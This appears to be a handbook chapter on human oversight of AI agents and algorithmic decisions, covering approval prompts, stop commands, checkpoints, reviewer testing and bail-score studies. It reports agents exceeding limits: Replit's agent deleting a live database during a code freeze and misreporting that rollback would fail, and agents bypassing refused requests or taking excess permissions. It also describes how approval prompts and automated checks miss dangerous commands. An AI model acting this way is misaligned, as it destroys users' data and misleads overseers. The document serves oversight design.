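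A drill tests whether the fallback works and whether staff remember how to use it, but it can also cause damage. After Knight tested its disaster recovery over a weekend in October 2011, one of its trading desks kept using the test data when the market opened on Monday, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. The last step of any drill should be to check that the live system is using live data.

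## Approving, interrupting and undoing the actions of AI agents

Stopping an AI agent partway through a task can leave some payments sent, some letters unsent and a database half updated. Whoever stops it has to find out which actions it finished and which of those can still be reversed.

Suppose the benefits office has repaired its register feed and tells an agent to fix the errors caused by the old register copy. The agent has to find the 40 claimants whom the office wrongly refused, then correct each one's address, send the payment, write a letter and delete duplicate scans from the file. This single instruction leads to 161 actions, counting the search as one.

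### What changes with a series of actions

Unlike a fraud score, which has no effect until a rule or a person acts on it, an AI agent takes actions as it works. Its mistakes can therefore take effect long before there is a finished result to review.

Early mistakes can also affect later actions. If the first search picks the wrong claimants, the agent can carry out every later step correctly and still pay the wrong people. Even a low error rate makes a mistake likely over a long job. If each of the 161 actions has a 99% chance of being right, and the errors are independent, the agent has about a 20% chance (0.99¹⁶¹) of finishing without an error.

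A reviewer can't always judge an action in isolation. To judge a £640 payment to a claimant, for example, the reviewer needs to know whether the claimant has already received it. Checking the finished work may not reveal a harmful action either. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent writing software can delete data or expose secrets without leaving any trace in the code it delivers. Similarly, a reviewer in the office could check 40 letters, find them all correct, and not learn that the agent had deleted an original tenancy agreement it mistook for a duplicate.

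### Pausing for approval

When an agent makes a payment, its language model produces a request to use a tool, with details such as the account and the amount, and ordinary software carries out the request. The pause for approval belongs in that software, because it can hold an action back whatever the model produces.

Before pausing, the software saves the agent's state, which includes the task, the plan, the results of finished actions and the exact next action. It can then shut the agent down and wait overnight for an answer without losing any work.

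The reviewer should see the action with its real values. A caseworker can check "Pay £640 to the account on file for claim 47950" but not "Use payment tool". The software should also work out the action's effects itself, for example by counting the files a deletion would remove, because the agent's summary may be wrong. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, suggest that the approval prompt should show whether anyone can undo the action, and how.

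The reviewer can approve the action, edit it or refuse it. An approval should cover only what was on the screen, so if the payment amount changes afterwards, the software has to request approval again. An edit has to apply to the rest of the task. If the reviewer removes two people from a payment list of 40, the agent must not then write to all 40.

Salerno and colleagues argue that people need separate ways to refuse one action and to rule out a whole approach. One developer they interviewed had refused several requests from a coding agent, which then stopped asking and continued its work by another route. The developer couldn't tell whether the new route respected the limits they had tried to set. An agent that makes payments for an office, for example, should have separate buttons for "don't pay into this account" and "don't pay this person".

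When the agent resumes, it must not repeat a step. The software can record "about to pay" before each payment and "paid" after it. If the connection fails between the two, the software looks up the payment's unique number in the payment system before trying again. After a long pause it should also check that the facts still hold, since a colleague may have paid the claimant over the weekend.

### A stop command that doesn't depend on the agent

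OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people can connect to their email. In early 2026, one user watched it delete messages from her inbox. She said she could not stop it from her phone.

A dependable command to stop an agent goes to the software that carries out its actions, or to the email service itself, and takes away the agent's access. It works even if the model is busy, doesn't follow an instruction to stop, or has crashed. People often type "stop" into the chat instead, but the model has to process that message like any other text, and may not do so until after the agent deletes the next batch of emails.

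The stop command also has to reach everything the agent has started, including other agents and jobs scheduled for later. The supervisor must be able to give the command from wherever they are likely to be, which for an email agent includes from a phone. A milder option that blocks changes but lets the agent keep reading helps a supervisor who is only uneasy avoid abandoning the task.

Once the agent stops, the software should list each action as finished, not started, or uncertain. A payment that went out just as the supervisor pressed the stop button is uncertain until the bank confirms it.

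### Replit's deleted database

Replit is a service whose agent builds software from plain-language instructions. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a business community for software companies, was using it to build an application. After nine days the agent deleted the live database, which held 1,206 executive records and more than 1,196 company profiles, according to SaaStr's *Replit's New Release Address Most of the Challenges We Hit Vibe Coding*.

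Lemkin had given the agent written instructions that should have prevented this. According to SFist's *Local Company's AI Agent Panics, Deletes Production Data, Then Hallucinates a Cover-Up* (2025), the agent was supposed to show all proposed changes before making them. Lemkin also said the deletion happened during a code freeze, a period when nobody is meant to change the software. But both rules existed only as text for the model to follow. The agent still had direct access to the live database, and no other software blocked its changes.

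The agent then wrongly told Lemkin that a rollback would not work. He recovered the data manually, as Fortune's *AI coding tool Replit wiped database, called it a catastrophic failure* (2025) reported. If he had believed the agent, he might have given up on data that still existed. Information about what can be recovered should come from the backup system.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and, according to NDTV, promised a refund and an investigation. He announced three changes:

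- automatic separation of the live database from the one used for development
- better rollback
- a planning-only mode, in which the user and the agent can discuss changes without making any.

The separation is the most valuable of these because it doesn't rely on anyone noticing a problem in time. SaaStr credited Replit with fixing many of the faults, but still questioned whether people without a developer should use such a tool for commercial products that hold customers' data.

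### Checkpoints and compensating actions

A *checkpoint* is a saved state that the software can return to. Replit's *Checkpoints and Rollbacks* describes snapshots that include the project's files, the conversation with the agent and any connected databases. According to Replit's *How to vibe code*, a dialog shows what a rollback will affect before it begins, with a separate checkbox for the database. Users can also preview an old checkpoint. Neon, which supplies the database technology, explains that the preview runs on a temporary branch of the database, so nothing the user does there affects the live data.

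Someone still has to consider the consequences before rolling back an agent's actions. If the benefits office restores its database to 9 am, it erases the agent's mistakes since then but also loses every claim that has arrived. Replit's rollback also restores the agent's memory to the earlier point, so the agent has no record of what went wrong. Unless someone changes its instructions or access, it may well repeat the mistakes.

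A rollback can't undo anything that has left the system, such as a payment or a letter. The office then needs a *compensating action*, which offsets the first one. It can ask a claimant to return a mistaken payment, or send a second letter correcting the first. Neither restores the earlier situation, because the claimant may have spent the money or cancelled a doctor's appointment to deal with the letter. A compensating action can also do harm, so it needs the same checks as any other action.

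The office can write down the compensating action for each tool before the agent uses it. If nobody can think of one, the tool needs an approval prompt or shouldn't be available to the agent.

### Sorting actions by reversibility and reach

How closely a person should check an action depends on whether someone can undo it and on how many people or records it affects.

| Action | In an office | In programming | Control |
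|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to undo, narrow reach | Move an email to another folder | Edit a file in a private copy | Let it run and log it |
| Easy to undo, wide reach | Change the status of 400 claims, with the old values saved | Rename a function in a program that many teams use | Checkpoint first, then review the whole batch |
| Hard to undo, narrow reach | Send one letter or payment | Publish a small correction to a live website | Approve it beforehand |
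| Hard to undo, wide reach | Email every claimant | Delete a live database | Two people, or no access for the agent |

Whether someone can undo an action often depends more on the system than on the action. Deleting an email is harmless if the message stays in a recoverable folder for 30 days. The office could make deletion, the most dangerous part of the clean-up, one of the safest by replacing the agent's "delete" tool with one that moves scans into such a folder.

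In a survey by Salerno and colleagues, 98.1% of the developers who answered permission questions were more willing to allow read-only access than other kinds, but 61.7% would never let an agent see sensitive data. Nobody can undo a disclosure, so an agent that reads medical letters shouldn't also be able to send email freely.

Irreversible actions seem to be rare. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 998,481 actions by agents running on the company's Claude models and classed only 0.8% as irreversible. At that rate, an agent that takes 500 actions a day would need a person's approval for about four of them. However, Claude classified each action without seeing what came before or after it. Nearly half of the actions were also in software engineering, whereas 80 of the 161 actions in the office's clean-up are payments and letters.

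### What people do with approval prompts

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask for permission before each action by default. Users approved 97% of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). They rejected 39% of the plans that the agent presented for approval.

This approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless, just as the 95% of VioGén scores left unchanged by Spanish police didn't. Anthropic acknowledges that most of the commands were probably safe. The company ran an experiment to find out whether people would notice a dangerous command.

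The study hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. They knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. The testers refused the command 13.6% of the time. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

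Anthropic also ran the same commands through its *auto mode*, in which a separate automated check replaces most prompts. The check blocked 89%. The company's figures make it possible to work out how the two overlapped:

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Check allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Here, the person added almost nothing to the automated check. Using both would have stopped 943 of the dangerous commands, compared with 937 for the check alone.

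Anthropic was testing its own product, which is more attractive if it can run longer unsupervised. The participants worked in an environment built for the study, so they had no project of their own to lose. A developer might check a command more carefully if it could delete a year's work, or might be in more of a hurry than a paid participant. The result is still hard to dismiss, because the commands were clearly dangerous and most participants approved them even early in the session.

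### Why careful people approve without reading

Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. About half carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, but 61% of these reviewers often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Of the other developers, 67% did the same, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

One explanation is that a reviewer can return to finished code, while an approval prompt interrupts other work and requires a developer to predict what an action will do. Developers who inspected *diffs*, which show line by line what has changed, were less likely to approve four of the riskier types of action without checking them. This fits the advice to show an action's effects, though the survey can't establish that the diffs made people more careful.

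Knowing about the dangers didn't seem to make developers more careful. Of the developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The gap remained after the researchers controlled for how long and how often people had used agents.

These habits are self-reported, and a quick approval can be sensible for a familiar, harmless command. The survey also had no question about lists of commands that developers had approved in advance.

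In 18 interviews by Salerno and colleagues, developers gave their reasons. Some had seen the same request so often that they stopped caring. Others had too many requests to read, or relied on the *sandbox*, a closed environment that limits what the agent can reach. One complained that an agent is no faster if "every 10 seconds I have to click something". Another had three hours to deliver a piece of work and didn't read anything.

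In the survey that followed, 33.6% of respondents said they had become less careful over time, and 20.6% approved requests by default. Almost half believed they read requests carefully, but the experiment with planted commands suggests that some of them were mistaken.

Past approvals are a poor guide to what people want. After someone clicks "allow" 50 times, a tool might start to allow the action automatically, even though the person was only tired. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes a further risk. If developers train agents to win approval, hurried reviewers will reward plans that are confident and easy to skim, and these may be the hardest to check.

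### Letting software do the checking

Auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans in August 2026, and in October Anthropic announced the same change for most of its Claude apps. In this mode, a check lets safe actions go ahead and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own environment. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

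In one example Anthropic gives from its own offices, someone asked an agent to set up read-only access to billing data, and the agent tried to use a role with full control of the cloud account. An administrator could have reversed that in a minute, but until then the agent could have changed anything in the account. The check compared the agent's action with the request and blocked the action.

Anthropic examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. This evidence is weaker than the experiment's because users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and because a model graded the harm.

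Apollo Research, an outside company, tested the check with artificial attacks. The check missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic improved it. Anthropic says the check does not eliminate risk and still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

An organisation also needs to know how often the check wrongly blocks safe commands, since a check that blocked everything would also stop every dangerous one. At Gusto, a payroll company that uses auto mode, about 10% of sessions included a block, but that figure doesn't separate justified blocks from mistaken ones.

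The results may not carry over to other kinds of work. A command that erases a database looks dangerous to anyone who understands it, but a payment of £640 to the wrong claimant looks like a payment to the right one. The benefits office would do better with fixed rules, such as having software hold any payment that doesn't match a decision in the log or that goes to a bank account the claimant added last week.

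### Watching and interrupting

People who use Claude Code a lot are less likely to approve actions one by one. In Anthropic's February study, new users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of *turns* (stretches of work between a user's messages) compared with 5% for newer users.

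Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise, from checking each step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* makes less of the change, pointing out that experienced users don't intervene much more often. Both interpretations fit the data. The interruption rate nearly doubled, but even experienced users did not interrupt 91% of turns, and the study doesn't show whether their interruptions came in time to prevent harm.

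The most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%). Developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues gave similar answers. They stepped in when the agent had misunderstood the task (65%) or changed more than they had asked for (51%), and less often because it was about to run a risky command (34%). Interruption therefore seems well suited to keeping an agent on task, but it is a poor defence against fast, destructive actions such as a deletion that takes a second.

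Monitoring also requires a record of what agents do. Only 20% of the developers logged or audited their agents' actions, so most would struggle to reconstruct what happened while they weren't watching.

### Fewer, larger approvals or one for each action

Mitchell and colleagues favour letting an agent finish a logical unit of work and then showing the reviewer all the changes together. A reviewer who sees all 40 claimants together may notice that half of them never had an address mismatch, an error that is easier to miss when approving 161 actions separately, because each payment looks plausible on its own.

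Reviewing the plan, the search and each payment is also a better use of time than answering all 161 prompts. At 15 seconds each, the prompts take about 40 minutes. In that time, a reviewer could spend 10 minutes on the plan and the search, then 45 seconds on each payment.

The 39% rejection rate suggests that people engage with plans, but it doesn't show that they catch more errors. Someone may reject a safe plan because they prefer another approach, and Anthropic planted no dangerous plans in its experiment. Cutting the number of prompts won't be enough either, since testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session.

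Approving a whole plan at once also has a weakness, because a plan leaves out details. "Delete duplicate scans" is a reasonable step, but whether it does harm depends on which files the agent takes for duplicates. Salerno and colleagues interviewed a developer who gave an agent access to a whole workspace so that it could change one project. The agent also changed other projects, which its permissions allowed but the task did not include.

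Two experiments that Salerno and colleagues cite also count against relying on a single approval. In one, 48 people preferred confirming steps along the way to confirming only at the end, when an early error may already have spoiled everything after it. In the other, 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. Approving each action or using an automated review stopped more actions that went too far than rules people had written in advance. But people had explicitly approved most of the actions that went too far, so individual prompts did not work well.

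On balance, the evidence favours fewer approvals, as long as the agent can't do anything irreversible between them. The office can have the agent draft all 40 payments and letters but send none until a reviewer has approved the batch, so that any mistake found before then can be corrected by deleting a draft.

| Stage of the clean-up | Who or what checks it | If it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Plan and list of claimants | A reviewer, before any changes | Correct the search and run it again |
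| Address corrections | Software compares them with the repaired register | Restore the saved values |
| Payments and letters | Fixed rules first, then a reviewer approves the batch | Delete the drafts; after release, recover the money and send corrections |
| Duplicate scans | Nobody beforehand; the agent can only move them to a holding folder | Move them back within 90 days |

The batch approval now matters more than any single prompt did, because one careless click releases 40 payments. The screen should show unusual cases first, such as a new bank account or an amount far above the rest, and let the reviewer remove one claimant without rejecting the other 39. Some batches should also include a planted test case.

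A person should still separately approve some of the agent's actions, such as deleting original documents or changing the rules that decide who gets paid, with the effects spelled out in each request. These actions should be few enough that approval prompts remain unusual.

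## Testing whether reviewers catch errors

Two teams of reviewers can have the same override rate even if one does its work far better. Suppose Teams A and B each review the same 100 stopped claims in the benefits office, and each releases 49.

| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Good claims released, out of 60 | 45 | 29 |
| Bad claims released, out of 40 | 4 | 20 |
| Good claims still stopped | 15 | 31 |
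| Override rate | 49% | 49% |
| Right decisions, out of 100 | 81 | 49 |

Team B leaves twice as many people wrongly unpaid and pays five times as many bad claims. Tossing a coin would give much the same result. A manager could make Team B look useful by comparing it with refusing all 100 claims, in line with the model's output, which would be right only 40 times, but paying all 100 without reading them would be right 60 times.

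### Measures of override quality

The *catch rate* is the share of wrong outputs that reviewers correct, which is 75% for Team A and 48% for Team B. The *spoil rate* is the share of right outputs they replace with wrong ones, which is 10% for Team A and 50% for Team B. The office needs both figures because a reviewer could correct every wrong stop by releasing every claim, or avoid spoiling any right outputs by never overriding the system.

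The share of overrides that are right is less useful because it depends on the model as well as the reviewers. For Team A it is 92% (45 of 49). If a better model were used and only 10 of every 100 stops were wrong, Team A would release 7.5 good claims and 9 bad ones with the same skill, so fewer than half of its overrides would be right.

Time per case can help explain these rates. If refusals take two minutes and releases take 12, reviewers may be refusing whatever they have no time to check. But a target for errors caught per hour would encourage reviewers to rush. At 10 minutes a claim, Team A catches 2.7 wrong stops an hour. If it spent half as long on each claim and caught only 36 of the 60 wrong stops, it would catch 4.3 an hour but leave nine more people unpaid.

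The office should also calculate the rates for each group of claimants. Team A's 75% could mean that it caught the error for 40 of 48 wrongly stopped citizens (83%) but for 5 of 12 wrongly stopped foreign nationals (42%).

All these measures require knowing the right answers. The office can find some of these answers by investigating a random sample of decided claims, and can get the rest from seeded test cases.

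### Building seeded test cases

The best test cases are old claims that someone has investigated thoroughly, since a test based on reviewers' past verdicts would only measure whether reviewers agree with each other. The office changes the names, dates and account numbers, and two experts independently confirm the right answer to each case before anyone takes the test.

The set should include the kinds of error the model makes, such as stopping a claim because of an outdated copy of the register. It also needs claims the model was right to stop, or the office can't calculate a spoil rate. Each file must be complete enough for a careful reviewer to reach the right answer. If a reviewer tries to phone a landlord who doesn't exist, the software should reveal the test and record the attempt.

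The office must keep test cases out of its statistics and training data and ensure that they don't lead to real payments or letters. In child protection, a fictional report mistaken for a real one could send someone to look for a child who doesn't exist.

Reviewers may be less alert when errors are rare, so a test with an error in every tenth claim can overstate how well they catch rare errors.

### Testing staff fairly

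Staff should know that the queue contains test cases, though not which ones, and their representatives should help set the rules. Knowing about the tests may make reviewers more careful than usual, so the results could somewhat overstate how well they normally catch errors. Anthropic avoided this problem by not telling its testers about the planted commands, but an employer that secretly tests its own staff may lose their trust.

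Reviewers should see the right answer soon after giving their verdict, since they rarely learn how real claims turn out. The office should use individual results for training and support, and publish only team results. If reviewers could lose their jobs for missing a test case, they would have a reason to spend time looking for tests and to warn colleagues about them.

Real claimants shouldn't wait longer because of the tests. The benefits office's three reviewers have 80 spare minutes a day, so four test cases at 10 minutes each would use half that time.

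### How many test cases are enough

Suppose reviewers catch 30 of 40 planted errors, or 75%. The margin of error at 95% confidence is about

1.96 × √(0.75 × 0.25 ÷ 40) = 0.13

or 13 percentage points, so the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 62% to 88%. Halving the margin takes four times as many cases. The spoil rate is just as uncertain: if reviewers spoil 4 of 40 right outputs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 24%.

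If two of the four daily test cases contain an error, the office needs 20 working days to collect results on 40 planted errors. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the catch rate from 75% to 65%, it would need about 330 planted errors before a change and 330 after it, and each set would take eight months. A small office can therefore find out quickly if its reviewers miss most errors, but it would take much longer to detect a small decline.

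Comparing individual reviewers is harder still. If three reviewers split 40 planted errors, each sees about 13, which leaves a margin of error of roughly 24 percentage points on each person's catch rate, so any ranking would mostly reflect luck.

### Ability and readiness to override

A low catch rate can mean that reviewers can't tell wrong outputs from right ones, or that they can but hesitate to override. *Signal detection theory*, which psychologists use to study how people pick out a signal from noise, separates these two explanations.

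Signal detection theory assumes that each output gives the reviewer an impression of how wrong it is. Wrong outputs tend to give a stronger impression of error than right ones, but the impressions overlap. The reviewer overrides when the impression passes a personal cut-off. The reviewer's ability to tell wrong outputs from right ones is the distance between the average impressions the two give, and their readiness to override depends on where they place the cut-off.

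The usual measure of ability is *d′* ("d-prime"):

d′ = z(catch rate) − z(spoil rate)

Here *z* converts a share into a position on a bell curve. For Team A, z(0.75) is 0.67 and z(0.10) is −1.28, so d′ is about 2. A d′ of zero means reviewers can't tell wrong outputs from right ones.

| | Wrong stops released, out of 60 | Right stops released, out of 40 | Override rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
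| Team A | 45 | 4 | 49% | 2.0 |
| Team A, more hesitant | 30 | 1 | 31% | 2.0 |
| Team A, readier to override | 54 | 10 | 64% | 2.0 |
| Team B | 29 | 20 | 49% | About 0 |

Team A's ability is the same in all three rows, but the hesitant version makes 31 mistakes, the original 19 and the readier version 16. The office should therefore encourage Team A to override more often, unless paying a bad claim does more than 1.5 times as much harm as refusing a good one. Team B would also make fewer mistakes if it released more claims, but only because most stopped claims are good. Paying all 100 without reading them would lead to even fewer mistakes, so Team B needs better information or training.

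Outside pressure can change how readily people follow an algorithm's recommendations. American bail judges decide whether to release defendants before trial, often with a risk score to guide them. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that, just before a vote, judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Their decisions soon returned to normal, and how often defendants missed court or were rearrested changed little.

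A recommendation can itself change a reviewer's decision. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. A lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases. Albright suggests that a recommendation changes the consequences of a decision for the judge, perhaps because a judge who follows it is less likely to be blamed if things go wrong.

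The calculation assumes that the impressions follow two bell curves of the same width, and it gives no finite d′ if reviewers catch every error or none. With 40 planted errors, the rates used to calculate d′ are uncertain, so d′ is too.

### Comparing the model, the person and both together

A high catch rate doesn't prove that the model and the reviewer work well together, because the model may also lead reviewers into mistakes. Suppose a team of reviewers makes 81 right decisions with the model's output on the screen. That is more than the model would get right alone, but fewer than the 85 the team would get right without seeing the output.

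A full test therefore compares the model alone, the person alone, and both together. The office can assign claims at random to reviewers who see the model's output and reviewers who don't. Those who don't see it need an unlabeled mix of stopped and passed claims, since a queue of only stopped claims would reveal the output. To test the model alone, the office only has to compare stored outputs with the right answers.

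Gaube and colleagues use "synergy" to mean that a person and a model together outperform either alone, citing a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and others. They also cite the meta-analysis as evidence that overseers can fail to notice wrong outputs or to intervene effectively.

What a study measures matters as much as which conditions it compares. *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) studied how far customers of a large European savings bank followed investment advice from an AI system alone or from an AI system working with a human adviser. That question is important for a bank, but customers can also follow bad advice, so the answer alone does not show whether anyone caught the AI's errors.

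### A risk score and one judge in Wisconsin

In Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge decides soon after an arrest whether to release the person without a deposit or require cash bail. The Public Safety Assessment uses age and criminal history to score the risk that someone will miss court or commit a new crime. A formula turns the scores into a recommendation. In a randomised trial, the judge received the assessment in about half the cases. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, by Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, analysed 1,891 first arrests from the trial.

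Because of selective labels, the researchers couldn't know how people who received cash bail would have behaved without it. They could still compare the judge's errors with and without the assessment. Suppose the judge decides 1,000 cases with the assessment and 1,000 without it, and releases 700 people in each group. Without the assessment, 160 of the 700 commit a new crime and 540 don't. With it, 140 do and 560 don't.

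Because people are assigned to the groups at random, each group contains about the same number who would stay out of trouble if released. The judge with the assessment releases 20 more of them, so 20 fewer people face unnecessary bail. That judge also releases 20 fewer people who go on to commit a crime. The assessment has therefore prevented 40 errors, even though nobody knows what the other 300 people in each group would have done.

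In the real trial, the assessment did not significantly change the judge's errors, and the estimates were fairly precise. The judge's decisions matched the recommendations about 70% of the time without the assessment and 5.6 percentage points more often with it. The judge did not become clearly better at choosing which recommendations to reject.

No arm of the trial used the assessment alone to make decisions, but the researchers could calculate upper and lower limits for how well this would have worked. It would have led to more unnecessary bail than the judge imposed. With new crimes as the outcome, the judge alone was preferable if unnecessary bail was at least 1.78 times as harmful as a release that led to a crime. The corresponding figures in Ben-Michael and colleagues' 2024 preprint are 1.63 for missed court dates and 0.35 for violent crime. Below these values, the comparison was inconclusive.

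These results come from interim data on about 40% of the trial's cases, and the researchers present them as an illustration of their method. Harvard Gazette's *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) also describes them as one judge's track record, so they are weak evidence of how other judges would perform.

### Judges who override

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied many judges in a large mid-Atlantic city and found the opposite for most of them. It compared the rate of misconduct (missing court or being arrested for a new crime) among the defendants each judge released with the rate the algorithm would have achieved by releasing the same share. Fixing the release rate separates a judge's ability to predict misconduct from a preference for leniency, much as d′ separates ability from readiness.

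On average, judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. When they overrode the algorithm, 90% of the judges did worse than it and 10% did better. Nearly 70% did no better than random choice.

The good and bad judges overrode the algorithm at similar rates and for defendants who looked similar in the data, so an override rate would not have distinguished them. They seemed to differ in how they used information the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money, while the worse ones gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The worse judges also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which a different defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release.

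Courts assigned cases to judges almost at random, which makes the comparison credible. But the researchers had to estimate how detained defendants would have behaved, partly from the records of more lenient judges. They also assumed that judges should care only about misconduct, though the results were similar for different kinds of misconduct and different groups of defendants.

The results from Wisconsin and the mid-Atlantic city conflict less than they first appear to. The Wisconsin comparison did not hold the release rate fixed, and the recommendations were harsher than the judge's decisions. That harshness may explain the extra unnecessary bail even if the score predicted behaviour well. The judge could also have been unusually good.

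### When the right answer depends on values

A larger trial in Utah shows why "wrong output" can be hard to define. In *Triage Score*, Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026) analysed 9,855 first arrests. Judges made their decisions from paper files, with no hearing, and received the Public Safety Assessment in a random half of cases. This time the judges were harsher than the assessment. They imposed cash bail when the assessment recommended release in 52.7% of all cases where they did not receive it and 46.1% of all cases where they did.

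The more harmful the researchers assumed cash bail to be, the more often the results favoured giving judges the assessment. Under other assumptions, the results were unclear or favoured judges working without it.

Imai and colleagues point out that a risk score predicts what someone will do if released, but not whether bail would change that. Bail makes no difference for people who would stay out of trouble either way or commit a crime either way. It prevents some people from committing a crime and makes others more likely to commit one. Two defendants can therefore have the same risk score even though bail would help in only one case.

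To estimate these effects, the researchers had to assume they knew everything that influenced the judges' decisions. This is plausible because they had the same files as the judges, but the judges could also run their own criminal history searches online. The Wisconsin comparison of the judge's decisions with and without the assessment didn't need this assumption.

*Man and Machine* (Dyevre, 2026), a review of research on AI in criminal justice, concludes that AI tools have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

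### Do overseers correct discriminatory advice?

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran an experiment with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to test whether reviewers catch errors. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, describes the experiment.

First, 528 members of the public added up numbers for five minutes and played a game in which they could return borrowed money. The researchers used the results to train AI systems that predicted who would do well. The "generic" systems used gender and nationality, and they favoured men strongly and Germans somewhat. The "fair" systems left out both characteristics.

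Each professional then chose whom to hire or lend to from 12 pairs of applicants. Of the participants, 460 were randomly assigned to work alone, 474 to get advice from a fair system and 477 to get advice from a generic one. Participants knew which system they had, and those with the generic one were warned that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

Participants followed advice from the fair and generic AI systems equally often. Without AI, they favoured women and Germans. The fair system removed the gender gap but not the preference for Germans. The generic system reversed the gender gap, putting women at a disadvantage, and increased discrimination against Italians.

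Even when a system rated one applicant clearly higher, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, which Gaudeul and colleagues see as algorithm aversion. But the advice still shifted the overall pattern of choices, so an office can't assume that reviewers who often disagree with a model are free of its bias.

The way participants were paid makes the result harder to interpret. They earned more if their chosen applicants did well, and most would have earned more by following either system. Someone who followed the generic system may have noticed the discrimination but followed it anyway for the pay. In follow-up interviews, participants tended to put their company's interests above their own view of fairness. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to override and for feedback on whether their decisions were right.

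The European Commission (2025) concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. The experiment supports this for people who make quick choices from a short table. It can't show what happens when a recruiter reads a full application and meets the candidate.

A University of Washington experiment found that people's choices mirrored biased AI suggestions. According to HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*, participants picked three of five candidates to interview, first without AI and then with neutral, moderately biased or severely biased suggestions. The four qualified candidates had equal credentials, so participants could not tell from the applications that a suggestion was wrong, which may explain why the suggestions were so influential.

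### Why results differ between tasks

Reviewers are more likely to help if they have information the model doesn't use. The best bail judges used such information, and Allegheny County's hotline staff had family records that the faulty scores didn't reflect. But extra information isn't enough, because the worst bail judges had it too and gave weight to the wrong parts.

The model's own error rate also matters. If both kinds of mistake do equal harm and staff time costs nothing, the earlier rule for when to review a case, in which *p* is the chance that the output is wrong, simplifies to

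p > spoil rate ÷ (catch rate + spoil rate)

For Team A, this is 0.10 ÷ 0.85, or about 12%. The team is very useful when 60% of stops are wrong but harmful when 5% are, so the same reviewers could help with one model and do harm with its more accurate successor.

Practice with a model doesn't necessarily teach people when it is wrong. *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, an opinion piece in The Parliament Magazine, argues that the law should require tests of human oversight. It reports an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of the algorithm. This result is a reason to test experienced reviewers as well as new ones.

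### When reviewers make results worse

Suppose the benefits office introduces the better model, which wrongly stops only 10 of every 100 claims it stops. Team A catches 7.5 of those errors but releases 9 of the 90 bad claims. That leaves 11.5 mistakes, compared with 10 without review.

The office could review only the stops most likely to be wrong. Suppose 30 stops caused by an address mismatch include eight of the 10 errors. Reviewers who read only those 30 catch six errors and wrongly reverse about two correct stops. The number of mistakes falls to about six, and reviewers have 70 fewer claims to read. People whose claims the office refuses without review still need a quick appeal to someone who can change the result, and the law may require more.

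Narrowing the review won't always help much. Ben-Michael and colleagues tried to work out when the Wisconsin judge should see the assessment. The best rule they found was to show it only for defendants with high scores and a warning of violence, which reduced the error rate by one percentage point.

If reviewers perform badly everywhere, the remedy depends on the cause:

| Test result | Likely problem | What to try |
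|---|---|---|
| Low catch rate, low spoil rate | Reviewers hesitate to override | Remove targets and extra steps that discourage overrides |
| High catch rate, high spoil rate | Reviewers override too readily | Show which right outputs they changed; ask for a second opinion on doubtful releases |
| Catch and spoil rates about equal | Reviewers can't tell right from wrong | Add missing records, train staff, or bring in people who know the work better |
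| Good results alone, worse with the model | The output misleads reviewers | Show it later, or stop showing it |
| Low catch rate for one group | Reviewers share a bias or lack information about that group | Investigate those cases separately and check reviewers' overrides for bias |

Angelova and colleagues suggest learning from the most skilled decision-makers and limiting the discretion of the least skilled. The office could have its best reviewers explain their reasoning on difficult claims, or send them the cases where their extra knowledge matters most. Limiting one person's discretion requires far more evidence than a few missed test cases.

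If changes to the review don't help, the office should withdraw the model when people do better without it. If the model does better alone, the office can stop routine review if the law allows, but it still needs random checks and appeals. If even the best arrangement harms too many people, the office shouldn't use the model for this decision. Ben Green wants agencies to consider that option before they adopt an algorithm.

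## Fitting override tools into agile development

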